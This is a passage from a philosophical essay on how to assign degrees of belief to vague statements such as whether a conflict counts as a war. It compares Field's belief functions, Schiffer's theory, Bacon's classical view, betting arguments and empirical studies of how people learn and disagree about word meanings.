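Field treats P as a device for calculating Q, not as a description of the reasoner's mind. If the reasoner is certain that the clash is borderline, Q is 0 for both "it was a war" and "it wasn't". But Q is 1 for "it was a war or it wasn't", because that is a truth of logic and so determinately true.

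These numbers break additivity, because the credences in "war" and "not war" sum to 0 while the credence that one or the other is true is 1. Field thinks Williamson's argument fails at its two "if" premises taken together. The reasoner fully believes the opening premise and gives the conclusion a credence of 0. The two "if" premises together also get 0, because the reasoner doesn't accept that whatever is true is determinately true.

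The same formula works for forecasts. After B called up its reserves, the reasoner gave 0.31 to full-scale fighting, 0.46 to limited strikes and 0.23 to no fighting. If limited strikes are borderline, Field's formula gives 0.31 to "war" and 0.23 to "not war". The remaining 0.46 is the probability that the year will be a borderline case. If the reasoner ruled out limited strikes, the values for "war" and "not war" would sum to 1 and Q would be an ordinary probability function.

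One objection is that Field explains what it is to *regard* a statement as indeterminate, but not what it is for a statement to *be* indeterminate. He replies by comparing indeterminacy to objective chance. Nobody can define the chance of a coin landing heads without going in a circle, but people understand it through its connection to how confident they should be of heads.

### How belief functions represent the missing credence

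Field proved that his degrees of belief obey the laws of belief functions. Glenn Shafer had developed these functions in the 1970s, building on work by Arthur Dempster, for purposes unrelated to vagueness. An ordinary probability function divides a total of 1 among the possible answers. A belief function can also give a share to a group of answers without dividing it among them.

| What happens | Share | What the share supports |
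|---|---|---|
| Full-scale fighting | 0.31 | "War" |
| No fighting | 0.23 | "Not war" |
| Limited strikes | 0.46 | "War or not war", undivided |

The belief in a statement is the total of the shares that guarantee it. "War" gets 0.31, "not war" gets 0.23, and "war or not war" gets all three shares. For the fully documented clash with 60 deaths, the whole 1 goes to the undivided pair. Additivity gives way to a weaker rule:

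Q(B or C) ≥ Q(B) + Q(C) − Q(B and C)

Field mentions that one could also report belief in a statement as an interval, from Q(war) to 1 − Q(not war). For war next year, that interval is 0.31 to 0.77. The reasoner got the same two figures, 0.31 when limited strikes did not count as war and 0.77 when they did.

But a belief function can look the same for someone who lacks evidence. A person who has never heard of A and B might also give 0 to "war", 0 to "not war" and 1 to the pair, without thinking that anything is borderline. Field discusses a similar worry about sets of probabilities, whose lowest values for a statement and its denial can also sum to less than 1. He replies partly that those lowest values often break Shafer's laws. He also suggests adding an evaluation of the credences to the model, on which exact credences are optional when evidence about an ordinary fact is thin, but misguided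 when the case is borderline. That seems right, but the missing credence was supposed to explain what "misguided" means, and on this proposal it is not enough without a separate judgement that exact credences would be misguided.

Field later changed his mind about logic, arguing in *No fact of the matter* that people need to reject excluded middle if they want to hold that some questions have no determinate answer. A reasoner who accepts this view no longer has to be certain that the clash either was a war or wasn't.

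### Schiffer's second kind of partial belief

Field's zero credences don't fit how people often react to borderline cases. Someone with no credence in either answer should find both easy to dismiss, but people who think about a borderline case often feel drawn to both. Schiffer (2003) builds a theory on this ambivalence. *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases* (Wright 2006) explains that the theory starts from the observation that vagueness typically comes with a kind of partial belief.

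Schiffer distinguishes standard partial belief, which should obey the probability axioms, from vagueness-related partial belief, which need not. A person waiting for a coin to land has the standard kind, since they half-expect heads and think the result will settle the matter. A person studying the clash half-believes that it was a war but doesn't expect anything to settle the question.

He then defines a statement as indeterminate if someone in an ideal position to judge it could rationally have a vagueness-related partial belief in it. He can't describe this kind of belief as the belief that there is no determinate fact, because that would be circular. So the distinction between vagueness-related and ordinary partial belief depends on the two obeying different rules.

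The main evidence that borderline cases need rules other than those of ordinary probability comes from sentences joined by "and". MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* gives an example with two coins. If both are fair, the credence that coin A lands heads and coin B lands tails is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose instead that coin A is borderline shiny and coin B is borderline old, and that someone half-believes each description. Multiplying gives 0.25 for "A is shiny and B is old", but MacFarlane finds nothing irrational in half-believing the whole sentence. With ten unrelated borderline descriptions, each half-believed, multiplying gives about 0.001.

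Fixing one definition of "war" for the whole sentence solved the earlier, related problem of the ten similar clashes. That doesn't help here, because the boundary of "shiny" is unrelated to the boundary of "old".

Schiffer's rule gives a conjunction the smaller of its two parts' degrees. Since both are 0.5 here, "shiny and old" gets 0.5, and so do "shiny and not old", "not shiny and old", and "neither shiny nor old". By ordinary logic exactly one of the four combinations holds, so someone who follows Schiffer half-believes each of four rival descriptions. He can say that this is what ambivalence is like, but the degrees are then hard to use for comparing alternatives. His rules also share a fault with Zadeh's, since they can give "the smaller conflict was a war and the larger wasn't" the same degree as "both were wars".

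### When vagueness and ordinary uncertainty mix

Most forecasts involve both kinds of doubt, and Schiffer's theory allows a person to have both kinds of partial belief in one statement. His basic law is that the person's degrees of standard belief in the statement and in its denial, plus their degrees of vagueness-related belief in each, must sum to 1.

MacFarlane found a case in which Schiffer's other rules break this law. John doesn't know how many hairs Frank has. He thinks there is a 0.2 chance that Frank is clearly bald, a 0.2 chance that he clearly isn't, and a 0.6 chance that he is borderline. For each borderline number of hairs, John knows how far he would lean towards "bald", and averaging these leanings splits the 0.6 into 0.39 for "bald" and 0.21 for "not bald". John's beliefs about whether Mary is tall have the same structure, and the two questions are unrelated.

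| John's belief | "Frank is bald" | "Mary is tall" | "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, in the statement | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Standard, in its denial | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Vagueness-related, in the statement | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Vagueness-related, in its denial | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The standard beliefs in the combined sentence and its denial follow ordinary probability, so they are 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.44. The vagueness-related belief in the combined sentence is 0.26, the smaller of 0.39 and 0.26, and the vagueness-related belief in its denial is 0.21, the larger of 0.21 and 0.14. These four beliefs add up to 0.97, which is 0.03 short of 1.

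John can easily repair the arithmetic by applying the min rule to each possible pairing of Frank's hair count with Mary's height, and only then averaging over the pairings. The vagueness-related beliefs become about 0.31 and 0.19, and the total is 1. But adding the 0.06 of standard belief to the 0.31 gives 0.37, which is the expected truth of the sentence under the min rule. The repaired theory is therefore Smith's theory plus a record of how much of each number comes from borderline cases. That record is worth keeping because the two kinds of doubt can call for different actions, but keeping it requires only one kind of belief.

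MacFarlane finds the idea of two dimensions of partial belief compelling but thinks Schiffer hasn't yet stated its rules. Schiffer doesn't say how to combine statements that aren't independent, or what independence means for vagueness-related beliefs. Field objects to two kinds of belief with separate laws, because in his own theory the Bayesian laws are a special case of the general ones. Wright, in *On the Characterization of Borderline Cases*, is broadly sympathetic to Schiffer but denies that vagueness-related belief is essential to explaining what it takes to have a vague concept.

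### What happens to the betting argument

The betting argument for the probability rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, seems to count against Field. For a forecaster with 0.31 in "war" and 0.23 in "not war", it goes like this:

1. Someone with credence k in a statement should be willing to buy or sell, for k × $100, a ticket that pays $100 if the statement is true.
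2. So the forecaster should be willing to sell a ticket on "war" for $31 and a ticket on "not war" for $23, which brings in $54.
3. Exactly one of the tickets wins, so the forecaster pays out $100.
4. The forecaster therefore loses $46 however the year goes.

The first step is questionable even when nothing is vague. Lawry notes that the argument assumes the same price for buying and selling. A forecaster could offer at most $31 for the "war" ticket but refuse to sell it for less than $77. The lowest selling price for the "not war" ticket would then be $69. A forecaster who sold both tickets at these prices would receive $146 and pay out $100.

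Vagueness affects the third step. If the year brings only limited strikes, somebody has to decide what each ticket pays, and that decision determines which credences are safe. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) proves the betting argument in a general form that also covers several non-classical logics, and Williams explains how it applies to borderline statements. Suppose the rules fix a payout between 0 and the full prize for every statement in every possible outcome. Then a person is safe from a guaranteed loss exactly when some assignment of probabilities to the outcomes makes each of their credences equal to the statement's expected payout, as a fraction of the prize.

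The next table applies five payout rules to the forecast of 0.31 for full-scale fighting, 0.46 for limited strikes and 0.23 for no fighting. The rules differ only in the payout after limited strikes.

| Payout after limited strikes | "War" | "Not war" | "War or not war" | "War and not war" | Resulting theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on "war" or "not war", full prize on "war or not war" | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1 | 0 | Belief functions |
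| Nothing on any ticket | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0 | A three-valued logic without excluded middle |
| Full prize on every ticket | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.46 | A logic that tolerates contradictions |
| Half the prize on every ticket | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Zadeh's min and max rules |
| Half on "war" and on "not war", full prize on "war or not war", nothing on "war and not war" | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1 | 0 | Ordinary probability |

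If both sides lose a borderline bet, Field's credences are the safe ones. In that case, the forecaster who sold the two tickets for $54 keeps all the money after a year of limited strikes. Ordinary probabilities are safe if each ticket instead pays in proportion to the share of definitions that make its statement true, assumed here to be half for "war". So someone can keep the ordinary rules without believing in a hidden boundary, provided that bets pay out this way.

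Williams points out that a cancelled bet doesn't fit the scheme, because the refund depends on the price and isn't a fixed payout. If limited strikes lead to a refund, they don't affect the fair price. A ticket on "war" is then worth 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.23), or about 0.57 of the prize, and a ticket on "not war" about 0.43. These sum to 1, so Field's forecaster trades this pair of tickets exactly as an ordinary Bayesian would.

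With refunds, other combinations still violate additivity. "War" and "no fighting" can't both be true, and a ticket on "no fighting" is worth 0.23. A ticket on "war or no fighting" can only win or be refunded, so it is worth the full prize, not 0.57 + 0.23 = 0.80. For the clash with 60 deaths, every ticket on "war" is refunded whatever its price, so we can't infer what a person believes from their bets.

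The payout rule also affects learning. Suppose the reasoner learns that A and B were at war, not merely that someone said so. Field's rule for conditional belief keeps only the outcomes that are clearly wars, so the reasoner becomes certain of full-scale fighting. The rule Williams explores multiplies the credence in each outcome by the statement's truth value in that outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If limited strikes make "war" half true, the credences become 0.57 for full-scale fighting and 0.43 for limited strikes. The credence in "war" is then 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.79, so the reasoner is still not certain that there was a war after learning that there was one.

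None of this identifies the correct payout rule. Someone who thinks a borderline statement deserves no belief will think a ticket on it should pay nothing, and someone who thinks it deserves half-belief will think the ticket should pay half the prize. Williams notes that if the right belief is 0.5 but the ticket pays nothing, the standards for accurate belief and for safe betting conflict. One can then argue from the belief to the payout or from the payout to the belief. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński, in *Nonclassical probability, convex hulls, and Dutch books* (2022), likewise distinguish working out the laws that such credences obey from arguing that rational people must obey them.

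A platform such as Polymarket must rule Yes or No. This requirement makes step 3 true of its rulings, so credences about them should obey ordinary probability.

### Bacon's defence of ordinary probability

Andrew Bacon defends ordinary probability for borderline cases in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018). He accepts classical logic and holds that every proposition, vague or not, is true or false. A reasoner who knows every precise fact about the clash can then have a credence of 0.5 that it was a war and 0.5 that it was not.

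Bacon still has to explain why speculating about the clash seems misguided. In *Vagueness and Uncertainty*, a chapter of the book, Bacon (2018) considers the view that a credence in a vague proposition is just a pattern of credences in precise ones. He rejects that view but keeps one of its consequences, which he calls Rational Supervenience. It implies that two rational people who agree about the probabilities of all precise matters can't disagree about vague ones. Once everyone knows the precise facts about the clash, there is only one rational credence in "it was a war", and no further precise evidence could change it.

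This answers Field's main reason for moving to zero credences. He thought a middling credence treats the clash like an unopened envelope, but Bacon offers another way to tell the two apart. People can rationally disagree about what is in an envelope, and opening it changes their credences.

But the answer assumes that a rational person can have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in some proposition even given a complete precise description of the world. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, states this premise separately and calls it "Middling Credence". Field rejects it, and thinks the credence should be 0 for a plainly borderline case such as the clash. Bacon's principle shows that a middling credence needn't be speculation, but not that a rational person should have one.

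One of Bacon's direct arguments against Field concerns a conflict so close to the clear wars that it is unclear whether it is borderline. On Field's theory, a reasoner who is certain that this is unclear should give "it was a war" a credence of 0, the same as for the clash with 60 deaths, although a slightly bigger conflict might deserve a credence of 1. Bacon thinks that for someone with all the possible evidence, it is borderline whether to believe that such a conflict was a war. Field could reply, as he already allows, that "appropriate degree of belief" is itself vague and that there is no uniquely right way to assign the numbers. But this reply brings him close to Bacon's view of these cases, and neither position yet requires credences to be additive.

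Bacon's other argument appeals to betting, and it works better against Field's 2000 view than against his later one. In 2000 Field accepted that the clash either was a war or wasn't. If one ticket pays $100 if the clash was a war and another pays $100 if it wasn't, then someone who gave away both tickets for nothing owes $100 either way. Field can avoid this conclusion only by insisting that tickets pay only for *determinate* truth. His later view gives up excluded middle, so he no longer has to accept that one of the two tickets has won.

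The link between betting and belief can also count against ordinary probability. In *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, Santorio and Williams argue that someone who is fully confident of a claim should be fully confident that it is determinately true. It would be rash to bet everything on "it was a war" while thinking the case might be borderline. They show that this principle, combined with minimal further assumptions, leads to a puzzle.

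Ordinary probabilities run into difficulty with borderline cases. Suppose that learning "it was a war" would make the reasoner certain that it was clearly a war, and learning "it wasn't" would make the reasoner certain that it clearly wasn't. Ordinary credences in "war" and "not war" add up to 1, so the reasoner must already be certain that the case is clear one way or the other, and can never give any credence to its being borderline. Field avoids this because his credences in the two answers can add up to less than 1. Bacon has to reject that assumption about learning and allow that a person can be certain that something was a war while suspecting that it is a borderline case.

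Schiffer's argument about "and" also remains. If three unrelated borderline statements each have a credence of 0.5, ordinary probability gives their conjunction 0.125, and Bacon's book doesn't discuss why half-believing the conjunction seems reasonable. The best available reply is the one about rival descriptions, because ordinary probability gives each of the four combinations of "shiny" and "old" 0.25, while Schiffer's rule gives each of them 0.5.

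Rational Supervenience has a further problem with contested concepts. Suppose two historians agree on every precise fact about the clash, including what each government said and how everyone uses the word "war". One has a credence of 0.8 that it was a war, and the other has 0.3. By Bacon's principle, at least one of them is irrational or doesn't fully grasp the concept of war. That conclusion may be acceptable for "bald" when the difference is small. But people who know the subject well normally disagree this way about "war", and Gallie thought respectable arguments could sustain such disagreement indefinitely.

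## Where the weights on definitions come from and how exact they can be

The weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 on the four definitions of war were illustrative. To use such weights in a real forecast, a reasoner needs evidence for them, and the obvious source is how people use the word.

### Learning a definition from examples

People often learn what a word covers from a few examples, without anyone pointing out things it doesn't cover. Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, explains how this could work. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about what the word covers, each with a prior weight, and assumes that every example is a random draw from the things the word really covers. If hypothesis h covers |h| things, the chance of drawing any particular one of them is 1/|h|. For n independent draws:

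P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h covers all the examples, and 0 if it doesn't

A narrow hypothesis that fits the examples becomes more probable relative to a broad one, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. If "war" covered every border shooting, three randomly chosen wars would be very unlikely to all be enormous.

Suppose the historical record contains 200 armed clashes between states. A historian picks examples at random from the ones she counts as wars, and each example is an undeclared conflict with more than 1,000 deaths.

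| Definition | Clashes it covers | Weight before | After one example | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any armed force | 200 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.0005 |
| At least 25 deaths | 80 | 0.3 | 0.152 | 0.012 |
| At least 1,000 deaths | 20 | 0.4 | 0.808 | 0.988 |
| A declaration of war | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

After one example, the weight in the third row is 0.4 × 1/20, or 0.02, divided by the total for all the rows, 0.02475, which gives about 0.81. The credence that an undeclared clash with 60 deaths was a war in the historian's sense is the combined weight of the first two definitions. It falls from 0.5 to 0.19 after one example and to 0.012 after three.

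The result depends heavily on who chose the examples. Suppose the reasoner had picked the same three conflicts and asked the historian whether each was a war. All three surviving definitions count each conflict as a war, so a "yes" is certain under any of them. Their weights therefore keep the same ratios and rescale to 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44, and the credence that the 60-death clash was a war *rises* to 0.56. Tenenbaum calls this way of updating "weak Bayes" and considers it a natural model when the learner or a random process picks the cases. The reasoner also updated this way earlier, when it learned from a speaker's verdict on a clash.

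People don't get most of their examples of wars in either of these ways. Historians tend to write about famous wars, so a reader who treated the wars in their books as a random sample would conclude that a conflict needs far more deaths to count as a war than the historians believe.

Tenenbaum tested the model on six people, who saw dots on a screen and were told these were random examples of "healthy levels" of insulin and cholesterol. They guessed the rectangle the dots came from in 216 trials, with between 2 and 50 dots. They extended the rectangle further beyond the dots when the dots were spread out, and less far when there were many of them. The Bayesian model fitted this pattern closely with one adjustable number. Weak Bayes predicted the same extension every time, and a rule of choosing the smallest rectangle predicted no extension. Six people is a small sample, and they knew how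 the dots had been chosen, whereas someone learning the word "war" usually doesn't know how the examples were chosen.

### Inferring a threshold and a fact from one remark

A listener often has to work out what happened and what the speaker means by "war" at the same time. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman modelled this kind of inference for words such as "tall" in *Adjectival Vagueness in a Bayesian Model of Interpretation* (2017). In their model, speakers choose remarks that are worth making, so a listener can rule out meanings that would have made the remark pointless.

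Here is the model applied to war. Let D be the number of deaths, θ the threshold for "war", and u what the speaker says. The model begins with an imaginary literal listener, who knows θ and simply believes u:

L₀(D | u, θ) = P(D | u is true, given θ)

The speaker prefers remarks that would help this listener to identify D, but each remark has a cost in effort, C(u):

S₁(u | D, θ) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(D | u, θ) − C(u)])

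The number α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The real listener, who knows neither D nor θ, then reasons backwards from the remark to both:

L₁(D, θ | u) ∝ S₁(u | D, θ) × P(D) × P(θ)

Every threshold starts with the same probability, so any preference among them has to come from this reasoning.

Suppose a conflict killed 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people, and the speaker can either say "It was a war" or say nothing. The remark carries a penalty of 1, silence carries none, and α is 4. T is the listener's prior credence that the conflict reaches the threshold. If the conflict does reach it, the speaker's equation simplifies to a chance of 1 / (1 + e⁴ × T⁴) of saying "war", where e⁴ is about 54.6. For a threshold of 100 deaths, T is 0.40 and the chance is 0.42.

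| Deaths | Prior credence in this toll | T, if this is the threshold | Chance of saying "war" | Weight on this threshold after the remark | Credence in this toll after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.286 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.370 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.316 |

A threshold of 10 deaths loses almost all its weight because every conflict on the list would then count as a war, and nobody would bother to say so. A threshold of 10,000 loses weight because the remark would rarely be true. The listener now favours the thresholds in between, and its credence that at least 1,000 people died rises from 0.15 to 0.69. If the listener later learns that the toll was 100 and keeps the same weights on the thresholds, its credence that a conflict of that size counts as a war is the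 total weight on thresholds of 100 or less, which is 0.05 + 0.44 = 0.49.

The weights on the thresholds also depend on the prior credences in the death tolls. If the prior credences in the four tolls were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same remark would put a weight of 0.64 on the threshold of 10,000, and the credence that a conflict with 100 deaths counts as a war would be only 0.16. This dependence suits "tall", which requires more height in a basketball player than in a jockey. It is less convincing for "war", because a lawyer deciding whether prisoners have legal protection wouldn't accept that a violent decade raises the threshold for war.

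### Evidence that people hold different definitions

Studies of ordinary nouns suggest that people's definitions differ considerably, even when nothing political depends on the word. The source and precision of the weights would matter little if everyone had roughly the same definition.

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, asked 250 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven to judge, yes or no, whether items belonged to eight categories, including fish, tools, vegetables and sports, with 24 items for each category. The study separates two reasons people might disagree. They might use different cut-offs on the same scale, as when two people both think sports are strenuous but differ about how strenuous an activity must be to count as one. Or they might use different criteria, as when one person cares about exertion and another about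 rules and competition. Verheyen and Storms call the second kind of disagreement "ambiguity", though the criteria needn't amount to separate dictionary meanings.

The two kinds of disagreement leave different patterns in the answers. If everyone judges sports by exertion, anyone who accepts darts also accepts hiking, apart from occasional slips. If some people judge by rules instead, they tend to accept darts and reject hiking. The researchers' model sorts people into hidden groups. Each group ranks the items in its own order, and each person within a group has their own cut-off. The researchers fitted the model with between one and five groups. At least one category needed more than one group, so different cut-offs could not explain all the disagreement. The groups emphasised different features of the categories.

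These were students of the same subject, in the same year, at one university. A population that includes soldiers, lawyers and refugees probably has at least as many criteria for "war". A list of definitions that differ only in the number of deaths they require would miss this kind of disagreement.

One person may also have several definitions. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019), 60 students answered 132 questions about category membership, such as whether chess is a sport, in each of two sessions. They often contradicted their earlier answers, and the paper attributes several of these contradictions to a change of criteria between the sessions. So what a reasoner learns about a speaker's definition in one conversation may not hold in the next.

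Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a concept a population holds. They recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each person an animal or an American politician. Each participant answered 36 questions twice, in the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" The researchers then used a statistical model to group people who gave similar answers, without fixing the number of groups in advance. The model allowed for careless answers, so that noise wouldn't be counted as another version of the concept.

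People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, while agreement between different people averaged 50%. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people ranged from 33% to 62% across concepts. On a question with two options, random pairs from a large group must agree at least about half the time, so the measure is presumably stricter than simple agreement, and the contrast with 88% may be exaggerated. The groupings are better evidence, and Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions. Participants also expected others to agree with them more often than others actually did.

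A version of "finch" in this study is a pattern of similarity judgements, not a definition. Two people could disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins and still apply the word "finch" to the same birds. So the study doesn't show that there are ten to thirty definitions of "finch", let alone of "war", but it makes it hard to assume there is only one.

### Fitting weights to ratings

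Researchers can also estimate how gradually a vague word stops applying by asking people to rate cases. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) does this for "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". Participants read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, and rated the statement "Tom had his birthday recently". The survey collected 16,800 ratings, covering the four adverbials, six kinds of event and seven lengths of time, with 100 people per event.

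"Just" means minutes ago for brushing teeth and perhaps weeks ago for a holiday. Fitting a separate curve to every pair of event and expression would take 24 curves, so Kenneweg and colleagues used ten, one for each event and one for each expression. The event's curve converts the time since the event into a number between 0.5 and 1, and the expression's curve converts that number into a probability that the expression applies. A month after a holiday, the event's curve gives about 0.54, which makes the probability roughly 0.3 for "just" and 0.6 for "recently". A month after someone brushed their teeth, it gives almost exactly 1, and both probabilities are practically zero.

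The model's average error was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as with 24 separate curves. Some of that error is unavoidable, because the model is compared with individual ratings and the raters disagreed. A similar model for "war" could have one curve for the word and others for kinds of conflict, such as civil wars and naval clashes, so nobody would have to survey every combination.

The paper adopts the epistemicist view and treats the fitted curves as uncertainty about where each expression's boundary lies. But the ratings don't support this view over the alternatives. An average of 0.6 could come from 60 people who fully accept a statement and 40 who fully reject it, or from 100 people who all think it is somewhat true. A degree theorist could interpret the same curves as showing degrees of truth.

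### What usage can't settle

All these methods estimate what people call war, which answers some questions but not others. Marti and colleagues mention that the US Supreme Court once ruled that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. A good survey of how people use the word would nearly settle the question for a court with that rule, but it would teach a botanist nothing about tomatoes.

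People who dispute whether something was a war are often in the botanist's position. If a government persuades most of its citizens to call some fighting an "operation", a model trained on their speech will correctly lower the weight on every definition that counts it as a war. The government's critics still wouldn't accept that there had been no war.

Learning from examples also assumes that all the examples come from one concept, which is a problem when the concept is contested. Suppose one teacher thinks that war requires a state on each side, however few people die, and another thinks that it requires 1,000 deaths, whoever is fighting. The first offers a small naval battle as an example and the second a bloody civil war. A learner that pools the examples has to reject both teachers' definitions, since each excludes the other's example. It will settle on something broader, such as any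 organised fighting, which neither teacher believes. The learner can avoid this by keeping separate weights for each teacher, but then it has no evidence about which teacher is right.

### When the right definition isn't on the list

Even a reasoner who only wants to predict usage may have left out the definition that matters. Bayes' rule can't add it later, because a definition that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the evidence.

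The usual remedy is to reserve some weight for "something else", and the methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen give an idea of how much. Marti and colleagues used one of these to estimate how many versions of a concept were missing from their sample. Suppose a survey of 100 people finds 12 definitions of war, of which 6 have one supporter each and 3 have two. A simple version of their formula estimates the total number as:

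12 + (99/100) × 6² / (2 × 3) ≈ 18

So the sample is probably still missing about six definitions. A related method, Good–Turing estimation, estimates the chance that the next person will have a new definition as the fraction of people in the sample whose definition nobody else gave, here 6/100. The reasoner could therefore reserve a weight of 0.06 for unseen definitions.

The reasoner still can't estimate how likely next year's events are to satisfy a definition it hasn't thought of, but it can put limits on its credence in war between A and B. If the four listed definitions share the remaining 0.94 of the weight in their old proportions, they contribute 0.94 × 0.122 = 0.115 to that credence. The unknown definitions add between 0 and 0.06, so the total is between 0.115 and 0.175. If none of them is looser than "any armed force", which next year's events have a 0.30 chance of satisfying, the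 upper limit is 0.133.

That last assumption could fail. Someone may come to count a cyberattack without armed force as war, and Gallie thought that contested concepts change in ways nobody can specify in advance. The survey measures only how many definitions people hold now, so 0.06 is too low for a forecast about how they will talk in thirty years.

### Higher-order vagueness

Spreading weight over several definitions of a vague word can still create a sharp boundary between clear cases and borderline ones. Suppose the reasoner spreads its weight over every threshold from 1 death to 10,000 and gives none to anything higher. A conflict with 10,000 deaths is then a clear war because it meets every definition, while an otherwise identical one with 9,999 deaths is borderline because it fails at least one. But it is no easier to believe that one death separates clear wars from borderline ones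 than that one death separates wars from non-wars. The lack of a sharp boundary between clear and borderline cases is called higher-order vagueness.

The reasoner could let the weights shrink toward zero without reaching it. Then no conflict gets a credence of exactly 1, not even one with a million deaths. This removes the sharp line, but the line returns as soon as someone counts a credence of 0.999 as enough for a clear case. Supervaluationists face the same problem with the line between admissible and inadmissible sharpenings. Keefe answers that "admissible" is itself vague, as are the words used to explain it, and so on without end.

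Exact weights are less of a problem for an epistemicist, who takes them to describe a person's uncertainty and not the structure of the word. But it is still fair to ask why the person gives a definition a weight of 0.4 and not 0.41.

Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* raises this question about credences in general. Most people have a credence of exactly 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. But someone who had to state their credence that a neighbour has a tin of sardines in the cupboard might say 0.352 when they could just as easily have said 0.353, and it is hard to see what about them would make one answer correct. Forcing them to bet doesn't help, because they would pick the betting odds on a whim too.

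The weights on definitions are much more like the sardine case than the coin case. Someone who chose weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 could hardly object to 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.15, which lower the credence in war from 0.122 to 0.102, or to 0.25, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.05, which raise it to 0.142. These changes are small compared with the gap between the chance of war under the strictest definition, 0.01, and under the loosest, 0.30. So rough weights are still better than picking one definition, but they don't justify reporting the credence to three decimal places.

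### A distribution over the weights

One natural response is to be uncertain about the weights as well. The reasoner might give a probability of 0.5 to each of the two alternative sets of weights. Its credence in war is then 0.5 × 0.102 + 0.5 × 0.142 = 0.122, exactly what it was before. This always happens, provided the choice of weights carries no information about events. If qⱼ is the probability of the j-th set of weights, and wⱼ(d) is the weight that set gives to definition d:

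P("war") = Σ qⱼ × wⱼ(d) × P(d is satisfied), adding over all j and d

Adding over j first gives each definition its average weight and reduces the formula to the ordinary weighted sum, so for a single judgement the extra layer makes no difference.

The amount of evidence behind a weight affects how much the reasoner should change it in response to new data. Suppose two researchers both estimate that 40% of speakers use the 1,000-death definition, one from a survey of 10 people and the other from a survey of 1,000. Ten more people answer, and eight of them use that definition. The first researcher's estimate rises to 12/20, or 60%, while the second's rises only to 408/1,010, or 40.4%. A distribution over weights captures this difference, which is lost if the reasoner stores only the weight 0.4.

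But nobody can say why the distribution's own exact numbers should be 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.48 and 0.52, and a third layer would have the same problem.

### Sets of probabilities

A more radical response is to stop averaging and represent the reasoner's state of mind as a set of probability functions. The reasoner then counts as believing only what holds on every function in the set. If the set covers the two alternative sets of weights and everything between them, the reasoner's credence in war runs from 0.102 to 0.142. The reasoner therefore believes that the probability of war is below 0.2, but has no belief about whether it is above 0.12. When evidence arrives, the reasoner updates each function separately by Bayes' rule.

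Defenders of this approach, such as the philosopher James Joyce, think it is often the rational response to unspecific evidence, not just a way to allow for human limitations. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, illustrates the idea with an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportions. The credence in drawing a black ball should be 0.3. On this view, the credence in drawing a blue ball should be the whole interval from 0 to 0.7, because the evidence favours no part of that interval over another.

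By the same reasoning, someone with no evidence should have a credence covering the whole range from 0 to 1, and several philosophers have accepted this. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013) gives two arguments against this view.

The first concerns two urns, one containing only green marbles and the other containing marbles of unknown colours. Anyone should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second. On the set view, that means every function must give green a higher probability for the first urn, so no function can give it a probability of 1 for the second, and the second urn's interval can't include 1. Anyone should also be more confident of drawing green from an urn of a million marbles, all green except one, than from the unknown urn. That rules out every value from 0.999999 upwards for the unknown urn, so leaving out just the endpoints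 isn't enough.

Rinard's other argument is that such a wide set can prevent learning. Suppose that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and the reasoner's credence that they are all green covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A function that starts with a probability of p moves, after one green marble, to:

p / (p + (1 − p)/10)

A function that starts at 0.01 moves to 0.09 after one green marble and 0.91 after three. But a function that starts at 0 stays at 0, and however many green marbles appear, some functions started so low that they are still close to 0. The set still covers everything from 0 to 1, even after four billion green marbles.

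Both arguments apply to definitions. A reasoner might think, "I have no idea what this speaker means by 'war', so my weight on each definition is anything from 0 to 1." The speaker's remarks would then never narrow the range, even though remarks are evidence of what a speaker means. Someone who agrees with Gallie might welcome this result for the question of which definition people *ought* to use, because they don't expect evidence to produce agreement on it. But the argument from the urns still applies. Whatever the right definition is, the reasoner should be surer that the Second World War was a war than that the clash with 60 deaths was, so its range of credences in the second can't extend to 1.

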